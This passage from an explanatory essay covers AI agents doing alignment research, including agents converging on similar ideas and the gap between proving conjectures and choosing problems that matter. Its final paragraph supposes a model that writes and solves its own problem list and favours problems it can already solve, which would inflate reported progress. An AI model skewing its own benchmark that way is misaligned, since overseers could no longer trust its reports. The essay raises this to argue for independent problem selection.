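Wen and colleagues found weaknesses in how their agents chose directions. Without different starting points, all nine quickly settled on similar ideas. The agents also performed much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when they developed ideas as they worked. But these results come from a model that Anthropic has since surpassed, and AI went from failing on the natural-latents conjecture to proving it in about 16 months. People may not keep their advantage in writing problems for long.

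However, proposing a precise variant of a conjecture is easier to learn than recognising which conjecture matters. A model can find out within hours whether its proof compiles, but nobody can tell it that quickly whether a problem captures a real difficulty in alignment. People still disagree about MIRI's 2014 list after almost twelve years. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train models to judge these vaguer questions. If that works, AI may soon write good problem lists too. For now, the evidence suggests that stating the right problem is a scarcer skill than solving it.

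Even if an AI system wrote excellent problems, the share it solved could overstate progress. A developer could have the same model write and solve a list of problems, then report the percentage solved. The model might unintentionally favour problems it could already solve, because it can state those most clearly. MIRI's researchers did something similar in 2014 when they chose problems that seemed tractable. If an AI-written list is used to measure progress, people or unrelated systems should therefore select the problems and fix the selection before the solver sees it.
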